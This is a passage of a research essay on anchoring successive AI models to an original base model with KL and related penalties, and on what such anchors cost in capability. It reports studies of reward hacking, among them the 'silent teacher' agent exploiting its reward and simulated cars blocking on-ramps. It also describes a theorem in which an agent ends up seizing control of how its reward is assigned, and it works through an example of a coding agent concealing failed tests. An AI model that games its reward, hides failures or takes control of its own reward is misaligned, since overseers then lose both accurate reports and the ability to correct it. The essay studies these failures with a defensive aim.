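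They study an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could be generating the human behavior and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. As data arrive, programs that predict the humans badly lose weight to those that predict them well.

For any program that predicts the humans well, we can write a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and from then on acts to maximize a given reward. Until the event happens, both programs fit the human data equally well, so their relative weights still depend only on their lengths. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one.

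The same addition works for every program the imitator considers, so when the event happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict a switch to reward maximization. Even if the humans would never behave that way, the imitator can't rule the behavior out, because it has no data on them in this situation and must give simple behaviors especially high weight.

This share is so small that a sample from the imitator would almost never show the switch, but an RL agent can look for the switch and make it more likely. Making the switch certain raises its probability by a factor of at most 2^Δ, which adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence per bit. If the addition took 100 bits, a KL divergence of at most 69 nats would cover everything the agent did afterward.

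This is their Theorem 1. For any reward and any event that has never happened before, once the event occurs, some policy can come as close as we like to the highest achievable reward while its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event, and a number that combines the target reward with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, plus a constant for the planning code. It does not depend on how long the agent lives or how safely the humans behaved.

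The agent can also wait for a suitable event before acting, because imitating the base model until then uses none of its KL budget. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that could secure the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of how people assign it, so near-maximal reward for such an agent is a sign of disaster.

More human data barely helps. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and affects it only because simple events that occur in the data are no longer new. There are always more simple new events, such as the trillionth time step, which is easy to describe and is new when it arrives. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

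The argument is a particular problem for a fixed anchor. The original base model's training data stop at a certain date, while later generations will encounter technologies, institutions and other AI systems that those data don't cover. The anchor will therefore extrapolate most often in the period when it is supposed to provide stability.

However, the theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no one can run, and it shows only that a dangerous policy exists within the allowed KL divergence, not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues regard the ideal imitator as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and they take its failure as a warning about systems that come closer to it.

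### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, to test whether part of the argument applies to real models. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model, wrote the student's lines. After each reply, a separate model scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference model for the teacher's lines.

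The team first tried a fixed KL penalty on every token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty was too weak to matter, and when they strengthened it, the agent never started learning. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less than the others.

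With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which always earns a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or make silence reliable, but it used almost all of that budget to push the conversation toward silence, and partly succeeded.

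Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty lines, the base model is also likely to produce more, so continuing the pattern adds very little divergence. The researchers then doubled the length of the episodes and kept the total budgets the same. This halved the divergence allowed per token, yet empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low average per token can therefore hide a complete change of behavior, so the researchers recommend monitoring the total.

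The agent's behavior was also probably much further from people's than from the base model's. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does in only one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the base model assigned too high a probability to people behaving this way, and the agent exploited the error.

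GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. RL did less damage under the tighter 10-nat budget, but the result was still clearly worse than with no RL.

Cohen and colleagues say their experiment supports the claim that RL can amplify simple behavior that an imitator fails to rule out. It does not test the claim that reward-maximizing plans are simple because they maximize reward, since silence would be simple under any reward. They also say that their base model and RL training were too weak to show the full failure described in the theorem. I find the one-off KL penalty the most important result for an anchor, since it doesn't depend on an idealized imitator. The penalty is one-off because language models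 continue whatever pattern is already in the text.

### Wording and consequences

KL divergence measures changes in wording without regard to their consequences. Suppose a model writes a long report and makes 100 choices between two interchangeable words, each of which the reference model would pick half the time. If the new model always picks the word its designers prefer, this change in style adds 100 · ln 2, or 69 nats, to the divergence. Now suppose an agent has to name the database it is about to erase, and the reference model would name the live one instead of the test copy 1% of the time. Always naming the live one would be disastrous, but it adds only 4.6 nats, a fifteenth as much as the harmless change in style.

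*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that some changes increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward, while very small, well-aimed changes can alter behavior substantially. RL also used far more KL to achieve a similar improvement than best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model selects one of n answers written by a model. The paper concludes that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Even within one method, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but not in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion, although their KL values were similar.

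Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty based on what an agent's actions lead to. It penalizes divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state of the world or each state-action pair. The usual penalty compares only the actions two policies would choose in the same state.

Their clearest example is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward gives too much weight to saving money on insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Over time, these small differences take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty for differences in actions stays small when this happens, while a penalty for differences in states is large.

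Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, written χ². It is the average, over the new policy's behavior, of how many times more common each state and action has become, minus one. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r under the reference policy, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where each gain is the improvement over the reference in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. The guarantee requires the penalty to apply to occupancy measures. They show that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide one in general.

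They tested the penalties in four simulated settings and in ordinary RL from human preferences. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy reward was average speed, and autonomous cars trained without a penalty blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | Language model |
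|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Every penalty prevented the worst reward hacking, which supports using anchors in general. But in the glucose and pandemic simulators, a penalty on actions alone did not really improve on the reference, while penalties on states and actions did. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A developer would have to choose the strength without that knowledge.

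The last column has gaps because the two kinds of penalty coincide for a model that writes one answer to one prompt, where there is no outside world to affect. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter once models hold long conversations and use tools, which is now routine, but did not test such agents. To apply the idea to an anchor, developers would need to know which states the original base model reaches in the same environment and train a second network to tell those states from the successor's. A raw base model may not get far enough in a long task to provide a useful comparison.

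Kwa and colleagues add that measuring KL divergence over states does not fix its weakness with heavy-tailed rewards, because a rare disastrous state increases the divergence as little as a rare disastrous sentence does.

### How far a flawed reward can be trusted

The standard picture of how distance from the reference relates to quality comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as Ackermann and colleagues later did in their summarization experiments. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, while its score from the imperfect copy of the gold model used for optimization usually kept rising.

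For best-of-n sampling, the gain was d · (a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. By this formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but the researchers found no clean rule for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They consider a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a KL budget K. If true quality varies among answers with a standard deviation of σ, the largest possible average gain is

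σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain K, extra divergence adds nothing, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. The model can then gain only on the proxy.

The useful budget grows very slowly with data. If p is one in a thousand and developers have 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 6.4, and ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats. The formula assumes, as a simplification, that rewards are independent and normally distributed. Still, the square-root-of-logarithm rule closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge, with an R² of 97% to 99% across three sizes of reward model.

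This gives developers a principled reason to limit distance from a reference, including across successive generations. If later generations collect little new human judgment, the distance they can usefully move from the original using human judgment hardly increases, no matter how many rounds of training they go through.

Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds overoptimization across model sizes and in methods that train directly on preferences, sometimes before a model finishes its first pass through the training data.

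But as the experiments with reference resets suggested, distance alone doesn't cause the harm. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) made the reward model more cautious instead of restraining the policy. They repeatedly used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, then trained it to lower its scores for those answers as far as the human preference data allowed. The summaries of Reddit posts it picked beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model's picks. They then used the cautious reward model to train a policy with RL and no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference, but it performed about as well as, or better than, policies from the leading methods they compared it with.

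An anchor helps most when the reward is poor, which is also when developers are least able to tell how tight to make the anchor.

### Proposed repairs

Cohen and colleagues would replace the imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. Suppose that under one hypothesis, people report a failed test 90% of the time and conceal it 10% of the time, while under another they always report it. The pessimistic imitator reports the failure 90% of the time, never conceals it, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time.

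A large enough set contains the correct hypothesis with high probability. When it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the humans. This prevents the failure in the silent teacher case. Requests for help also become rare over time.

Nobody has tested this, because the imitator can't be computed exactly and no good approximation exists. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, since every model in it might miss the same hypothesis. If the imitator were used as an anchor, someone would also have to answer its requests for help, perhaps decades after the original authors wrote their text.

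Developers can already limit χ² divergence instead of KL. With a χ² limit of 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million act can rise to at most 0.1%, compared with 9.5% under a KL limit of 1 nat. A rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand corresponds to a KL of only 0.013 nats but a χ² of about 1,000. This makes χ² much better suited to preventing rare disasters. However, in the language model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, χ² did only slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81), and the test did not involve rare disasters. A stricter divergence also doesn't help if the base model already overestimates how often people do something harmful.

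The silent teacher's training tested a KL budget for the whole episode. This is better than a per-token average because the total doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. But a budget of 10 nats still allowed a clear deterioration, and a much smaller one would leave little room for learning.

Other researchers penalize changes inside the model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies internal features that cause emergent misalignment and compares them with the same features in a frozen copy of the starting model. It penalizes a feature only for moving in the harmful direction, so a change of style is not penalized. Misalignment can still return if training continues for long enough. Elcock and colleagues provide some support for examining a model's internals. They found that changes in a model's internal representation of power-seeking correlated strongly with changes in its behavior (r = −0.95;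 the sign depends only on how they set up the two measures). They also found that sycophancy could partly recover during training while the internal representations kept moving away from the starting model, which behavioral scores alone would miss.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a model's output as well as to its tokens. For example, a summary of a conversation full of silence might look strange even if each line looked ordinary. The reader noted that someone would have to test whether good behavior produces more probable summaries, and no one appears to have done so.

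Another reader objected that any such scheme works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. People can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if the steps to it are unlike anything a person would try. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level, and say that penalizing inhuman behavior could hold back a system capable of far more.

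## How much capability would a fixed anchor cost?

The capability lost to a fixed anchor depends on how often the original base model already succeeds at what a successor has learned to do. Turning an occasional success into a reliable one takes only a few nats of KL divergence. Predicting human text much better than the original does, or solving problems it almost never solves, can take hundreds. The evidence is arithmetic on published figures and single training runs, mostly on small models.

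### Better prediction raises the penalty

Suppose the original base model answers a chemistry question correctly 10% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. A successor that gives the right answer 95% of the time has a KL divergence from the original of 1.99 nats on that question, and so does a successor that gives that wrong answer 95% of the time. KL divergence depends only on the two models' probabilities, so the penalty is as large for an improvement as for an error.

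The same is true of predicting ordinary text. A model's loss on a text is the average, over its tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each one. Let H be the distribution of human-written text, and imagine a successor that matches H exactly. Its divergence from the original base model π₀ is

KL(H‖π₀) = E_H[−ln π₀] − E_H[−ln H]

The first term is the original's loss on human text. The second is the successor's loss, which is the lowest any model can reach. The successor's KL divergence from the original therefore equals the original's excess loss, which is the number of nats by which the successor predicts human text better.

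Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the difference in loss between two models is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) reports perplexities on held-out educational web pages of 12.1 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6.8 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on more data. The gap in loss is ln(12.1/6.8), or about 0.58 nats per token, which comes to nearly 580 nats over 1,000 tokens.

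Cohen and colleagues allowed their silent teacher 10 or 20 nats for a whole episode. The totals are not directly comparable, because those episodes were shorter and the agent wrote only part of them. But at 0.58 nats per token, 20 nats would run out after about 35 tokens.

This calculation assumes that the larger model matches human text exactly, which it doesn't. The two perplexities don't determine its real divergence from the smaller model, which is an average over text that the larger model writes itself. A successor that did match human text exactly would predict the held-out pages at least as well as the 8-billion-parameter model, so it would diverge from the smaller model by at least 0.58 nats per token.

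RL rewards rarely measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. When all outputs earn the same reward, the optimal policy under the penalty is the original base model. If no reward tested the chemistry question, an anchored successor trained to its optimum would go back to answering it correctly 10% of the time.

An older technique avoids this problem. Lambert describes how the developers of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, added a term to the RL objective that rewards the model for giving high probability to documents from a pretraining corpus. They wanted to reverse a loss of performance on standard language benchmarks. The term rewards a model for getting better at predicting human text, whereas a penalty for diverging from an old model discourages that improvement. The technique therefore keeps a model close to what people wrote without tying it to a weaker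 model's predictions. However, predicting documents well doesn't determine how a model answers requests or uses tools, so I don't expect the technique to protect values by itself.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Suppose the original solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. To solve it every time with the least divergence from the original, a successor must keep the original's correct answers in their original proportions and drop the rest. Each correct answer then becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. Solving it every time takes at least 5.5 nats if the original succeeds once in 256 attempts, and at least 13.8 if it succeeds once in a million.

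Actual training does not find the policy that gains a capability with the least divergence from the original model, because it also changes style, length and format. Correct solutions may also look very different from anything the original writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, but that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. Current reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and an average divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 200 nats over 20,000 tokens.

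Tool use probably adds more. A base model from before software agents would give little probability to the exact syntax of a modern tool call. The tool's reply would also be unfamiliar to it, so it would predict the next step poorly. Where its predictions were confident but wrong, the penalty could block learning, as it did with the redefined arithmetic operators.

### Does RL teach abilities that the base model lacks?

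If RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, an anchor to the run's own base model should reduce capability only slightly. Researchers have debated since 2025 whether RL does mainly that. Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k shows how many problems a model can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL on math problems, using an automatic check of the final answer as the reward. The RL versions were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage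 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, the base model solved almost every problem that the RL model solved.

A model can reach a correct final answer by luck, especially in 128 attempts, so the team read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They found at least one fully correct solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RL model's 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

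Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the RL model's answers were under the base model. The answers resembled those that the base model was most likely to write. If this holds generally, a model diverges little from its own base model during a round of RL. But they tested only two problems, with 16 answers from each model per problem.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts the measurements but disputes the conclusion. RL typically samples a few answers to each training problem, eight in this paper. If even one is correct, the model's success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly solve the problem. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on a few favored solutions, which crowd out rare ones. As a result, pass@256 can fall even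 while the model learns to solve new problems.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter math model that they trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

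Their full method concentrates training on problems that the model rarely solves. On the 2025 AIME, it reached a pass@256 of 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO, a standard RL algorithm. The competition has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 19, 16 and 14 problems solved. On the other three benchmarks, the method's pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the base model's.

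Later results support parts of both positions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which outputs a model tends to produce without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL only made existing abilities more reliable, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that supervised fine-tuning left little for the model to discover during RL because it had already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

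*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond the base model if developers find the problems for which every sampled answer is wrong and arrange training so that the model can learn from them. It identifies these problems as the main obstacle because they provide no successful reasoning to reinforce.

I think the evidence now favors a middle position. Standard RL on a fixed set of problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but this results from how developers choose problems and when they stop training, and better methods do add some new solutions. The experiments used fairly small models and short runs, so they don't establish a limit on what models can learn from larger ones. Nor does failing 256 times show that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail 256 times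 in a row, yet making that success reliable could take as little as 6.9 nats of KL divergence from the base model.

These comparisons also favor an anchor because each measures a model against its own base model, whereas the original base model in the proposal would be several generations old. A modern base model may solve an Olympiad problem once in 100 attempts because its training data included many worked solutions, while an older one may have almost no chance. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger teacher clearly raised pass@k at every k they tested. Successors that learn from each other's solutions could therefore move much further from the original than they would through RL alone.

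An anchor may not preserve the solutions that RL crowds out. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a strength of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell a lot. This is only one setting, but it fits with reverse KL being weak at preserving the reference model's behavior.

### Developers have been removing the penalty

Language model developers increasingly train without a reference model. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that GLM-5, an open-weight model released in 2026, omits the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement." Moonshot AI's published recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's team tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final version.

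The change began with models trained on math and programming. Several open projects, including DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork's reasoning models, argued for removing the penalty because a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. Developers also have less reason to limit how far a model follows a reward they trust. Verma explains that a program that checks whether tests pass doesn't reward flattery, whereas a learned reward model can. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, most implementations still keep the penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook.

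Some regularization is returning as agents take on longer tasks, but its purpose is to keep training stable. Large training systems generate text with one copy of a model while they update another. The first copy can be slightly out of date, and its software may compute slightly different probabilities. In TMax, the resulting instability was absent in tasks with fewer than five turns and grew in those with more than ten. The GLM and Kimi recipes ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. This stabilizes each update, but it doesn't hold the model near any earlier one because both copies move together.

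To use a fixed anchor, many developers would therefore have to restore a penalty they removed because it slowed learning, and compute it against a much weaker reference model.

### Resets in prolonged training

NVIDIA is a partial exception. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) kept a small KL penalty while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on roughly 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They found the penalty helped prevent entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs become so uniform that RL has too few alternatives to compare.

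They kept the penalty because their starting model had already learned from a stronger model how to write coherent reasoning, so it was worth staying close to. They agree that removing the penalty often makes sense when RL starts from a raw base model, which is the kind of model the anchor proposal would use as its reference.

Even in this favorable case, the fixed reference eventually became a problem. The penalty strength was only 0.0001, but as the model moved away from its reference, the KL term dominated the training objective and the updates shrank. The team responded with what they call a hard reset, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. Over eight successive training runs, they did a hard reset when progress stalled or validation scores fell.

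The second run gives the clearest evidence that resets helped. Near the end of the first run, validation performance became unstable and declined. When the team simply extended that run, scores on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. The team then did a hard reset, keeping the other settings the same, and the scores began to improve again. The reset changed the optimizer as well as the reference, so the improvement may not have come from the new reference alone.

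Later runs are harder to interpret because the team also added instruction-following data, penalized answers that didn't end properly, doubled the number of sampled answers and finally allowed longer ones. Over the whole process, the model gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format, which the starting model often ignored.

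The resets restored progress by giving up the fixed reference. After the first one, nothing in the objective pulled the model toward its original starting point. This is a sensible trade for a company that wants a better reasoning model, but the anchor proposal would forbid it.

### When a penalty improves the result

The penalty looks better when the reward measures only part of what the designers want. The clearest figures, from *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, cover two image-generation tasks: placing the requested objects in a picture with the right number, color and position, and writing legible text in it. Neither task's reward measures whether the picture looks good. The table compares the starting model with versions trained by Flow-GRPO, an RL method. ImageReward, a separate model that predicts human preferences, was not part of the training reward.

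| Task | Model | Task score | Visual quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Starting model | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Objects | RL without KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Objects | RL with KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text | Starting model | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Text | RL without KL penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text | RL with KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 |

With the anchoring penalty, the model did as well or nearly as well on the task and lost much less visual quality, which was not part of the reward. Its ImageReward score even rose above the starting model's.

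The same paper also found that, in its own method, a stronger penalty for moving away from the fixed starting model produced better-looking images but slowed training. The team reduced the slowdown by weakening the penalty on low-scoring images, where the model had most to learn, and strengthening it on high-scoring ones, where reward hacking was more likely. A language model developer could try the same schedule, but it would penalize a model most strongly even when it scores highly because it has learned something new.

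The quality of the reference also mattered. Image models produce better pictures with guidance, a technique that makes the output follow the prompt more closely. The paper uses the guided version of the starting model as the reference because a strong penalty toward the unguided version can pull the trained model toward poor images. Penalizing a much stronger successor toward an old base model would make this problem worse.

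The image and reasoning results are compatible, because a penalty helps when the reference is already good at something the reward leaves out and hurts when the reference is bad at what the reward correctly measures. Both conditions would apply to a successor trained for long software projects. Automatic tests would leave out honesty and restraint, so an anchor might help there, but the original base model would be far too weak at engineering to guide that part of the work.

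### How the cost grows over generations

Better prediction can add only a limited amount to the penalty for diverging from the original. No model can predict human text better than the text's true distribution allows, so as successors approach that limit, their divergence per token on ordinary text levels off at the original's excess loss. New abilities can add to the penalty without limit, because tasks can keep getting longer and solutions can keep moving further from anything the original would write.

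If solving a problem earns one unit of reward and failing earns nothing, the closed-form solution gives the largest β at which the optimal successor solves the problem at least half the time. For the earlier coding example with its flawed reward, the last column of the table shows how often the successor conceals failures at the same β.

| Original's chance of solving the problem | Minimum divergence to solve it every time | Largest β for solving it half the time | Failures concealed at that β |
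|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 0.46 | 8% |
| 1 in 256 | 5.5 nats | 0.18 | 72% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.072 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 115 nats | 0.0087 | Almost 100% |

At a fixed β, the anchor limits ability no matter how many generations are trained. With β = 0.1, a successor trained to its optimum solves a problem less than half the time if the original model's chance of solving it was below about one in 22,000. Developers can raise the limit by lowering β, but this also weakens the penalty on misbehavior. If a bad behavior raises reward as much as a new skill does, and the original model showed the behavior more often than the skill, any β low enough for a successor to gain the skill is also low enough for it to pick up the behavior. Concealment could be such a behavior, because the human text used to train a base model contains a lot of it and very little research-level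 mathematics.

Suppose each generation has to solve problems that the original model was a hundred times less likely to solve than the previous generation's, starting at one in 100 for the first generation and one in 10,000 for the second. The largest workable β is then about 0.22 in the first generation, 0.043 in the fifth and 0.022 in the tenth. It falls in proportion to 1/n, and a chained reference loosens the limit at the same rate when the reward stays the same. Developers who relax a fixed anchor just enough to keep up would therefore allow about as much total drift as a chain. Their one remaining advantage would be faster recovery once someone corrects a flawed reward.

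## Can an old, weaker model teach a much stronger successor?

A weak teacher can pass some of its behavior to a stronger student, and in pretraining it occasionally makes that student slightly better. But a strong model trained only to imitate a weak one becomes weaker. Developers who use distillation as the anchor would therefore have to keep the original base model's influence light, and nobody has tested whether a light influence passes on values. The evidence comes from single training runs, mostly with models below 10 billion parameters.

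### Mixing human text with a teacher's predictions

During pretraining, developers can combine ordinary next-token prediction with distillation in a single loss:

(1 − α) · L_text + α · KL(teacher‖student)

L_text is the student's loss on the training text. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the teacher rather than from the text. Training is ordinary pretraining at α = 0 and pure distillation at α = 1.

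If H is the distribution of the training text and π₀ is the teacher, the student that minimizes this loss is

(1 − α) · H + α · π₀

This is a weighted average, because both terms reward the student for giving high probability to likely tokens, one under H and the other under π₀. Suppose a new pretraining corpus contains so much AI-written text that its coding reports conceal a failed test 30% of the time, while the original base model conceals it 1% of the time. The best student conceals 24% of failures at α = 0.2 and 7% at α = 0.8. Suppose also that answers to a chemistry question are correct 95% of the time in the corpus and 10% of the time from the original model. The student is then right 78% of the time at α = 0.2 and 27% at α = 0.8. Raising α reduces both concealment and accuracy, because the loss gives the same weight to the original model's honesty and its ignorance.

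Distillation during pretraining has two advantages over later on-policy distillation for anchoring a student to an old model. First, the teacher scores documents, which even an old model handles fairly well. In on-policy distillation, it scores text written by the student, which may look nothing like the teacher's training data. Second, the pretraining loss uses forward KL, which is better suited to preserving the range of human behavior than the reverse KL that on-policy distillation usually minimizes. However, the RL that follows can still erode what the student absorbs in pretraining.

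### Weak teachers in pretraining

Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers of varying strength, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and on six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each teacher then taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters, which trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. Lu and Liu tried six values of α from 0.2 to 1 and reported the best one for each measure. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes from a student with no teacher, where positive numbers are improvements.

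| Teacher size | Teacher's training tokens | Perplexity on similar text | Perplexity on other text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks | Best α for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 billion | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% | 0.2 |
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% | 0.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 10 billion | −1.4% | −1.1% | −0.4% | 0.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% | 0.2 |
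| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% | 0.8 |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% | 0.8 |

The second row is the most striking because the teacher was smaller than the student and had seen less text, yet the student's accuracy rose by a relative 1.3%, or about half a percentage point from a baseline of 40.1%. The student also became slightly worse at predicting text. Chance could explain a gain this small. Two models with 3.8 billion parameters, trained identically except for the random seed, scored 42.9% and 42.2% on the same benchmarks.

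The weakest teachers, which had 0.7 or 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on only 10 billion tokens, made the student worse on all three measures. Weak teachers generally worked best at α = 0.2, the lowest weight tested, so a lower weight might have worked better.

A larger gap between the models also hurt performance. When a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher taught an 8-billion-parameter student, with both trained on 50 billion tokens, accuracy fell by 0.3% and perplexity on similar text worsened by 3.2%. The gap between an original base model and its successors would eventually be much larger.

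*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) studied teachers and students from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It found that a teacher's size and amount of training affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. Some students outperformed their teachers. A teacher could also be too good, because a small student struggled to match its predictions. Lu and Liu saw the same pattern on text similar to the training data, but the teacher's loss did not reliably predict the student's performance on other text or on benchmarks.

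Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation cannot beat ordinary pretraining when both methods have enough data or compute. Frontier developers have plenty of data and compute, so they should not expect an old teacher to make a successor more capable. They would have to justify using one on safety grounds.

### Could so light a weight carry values?

Both studies measured how well students predict text, and Lu and Liu also tested knowledge and reasoning, but neither study measured values. A scaling law for loss would give the same prediction for two teachers with equal loss, even if their values were very different.

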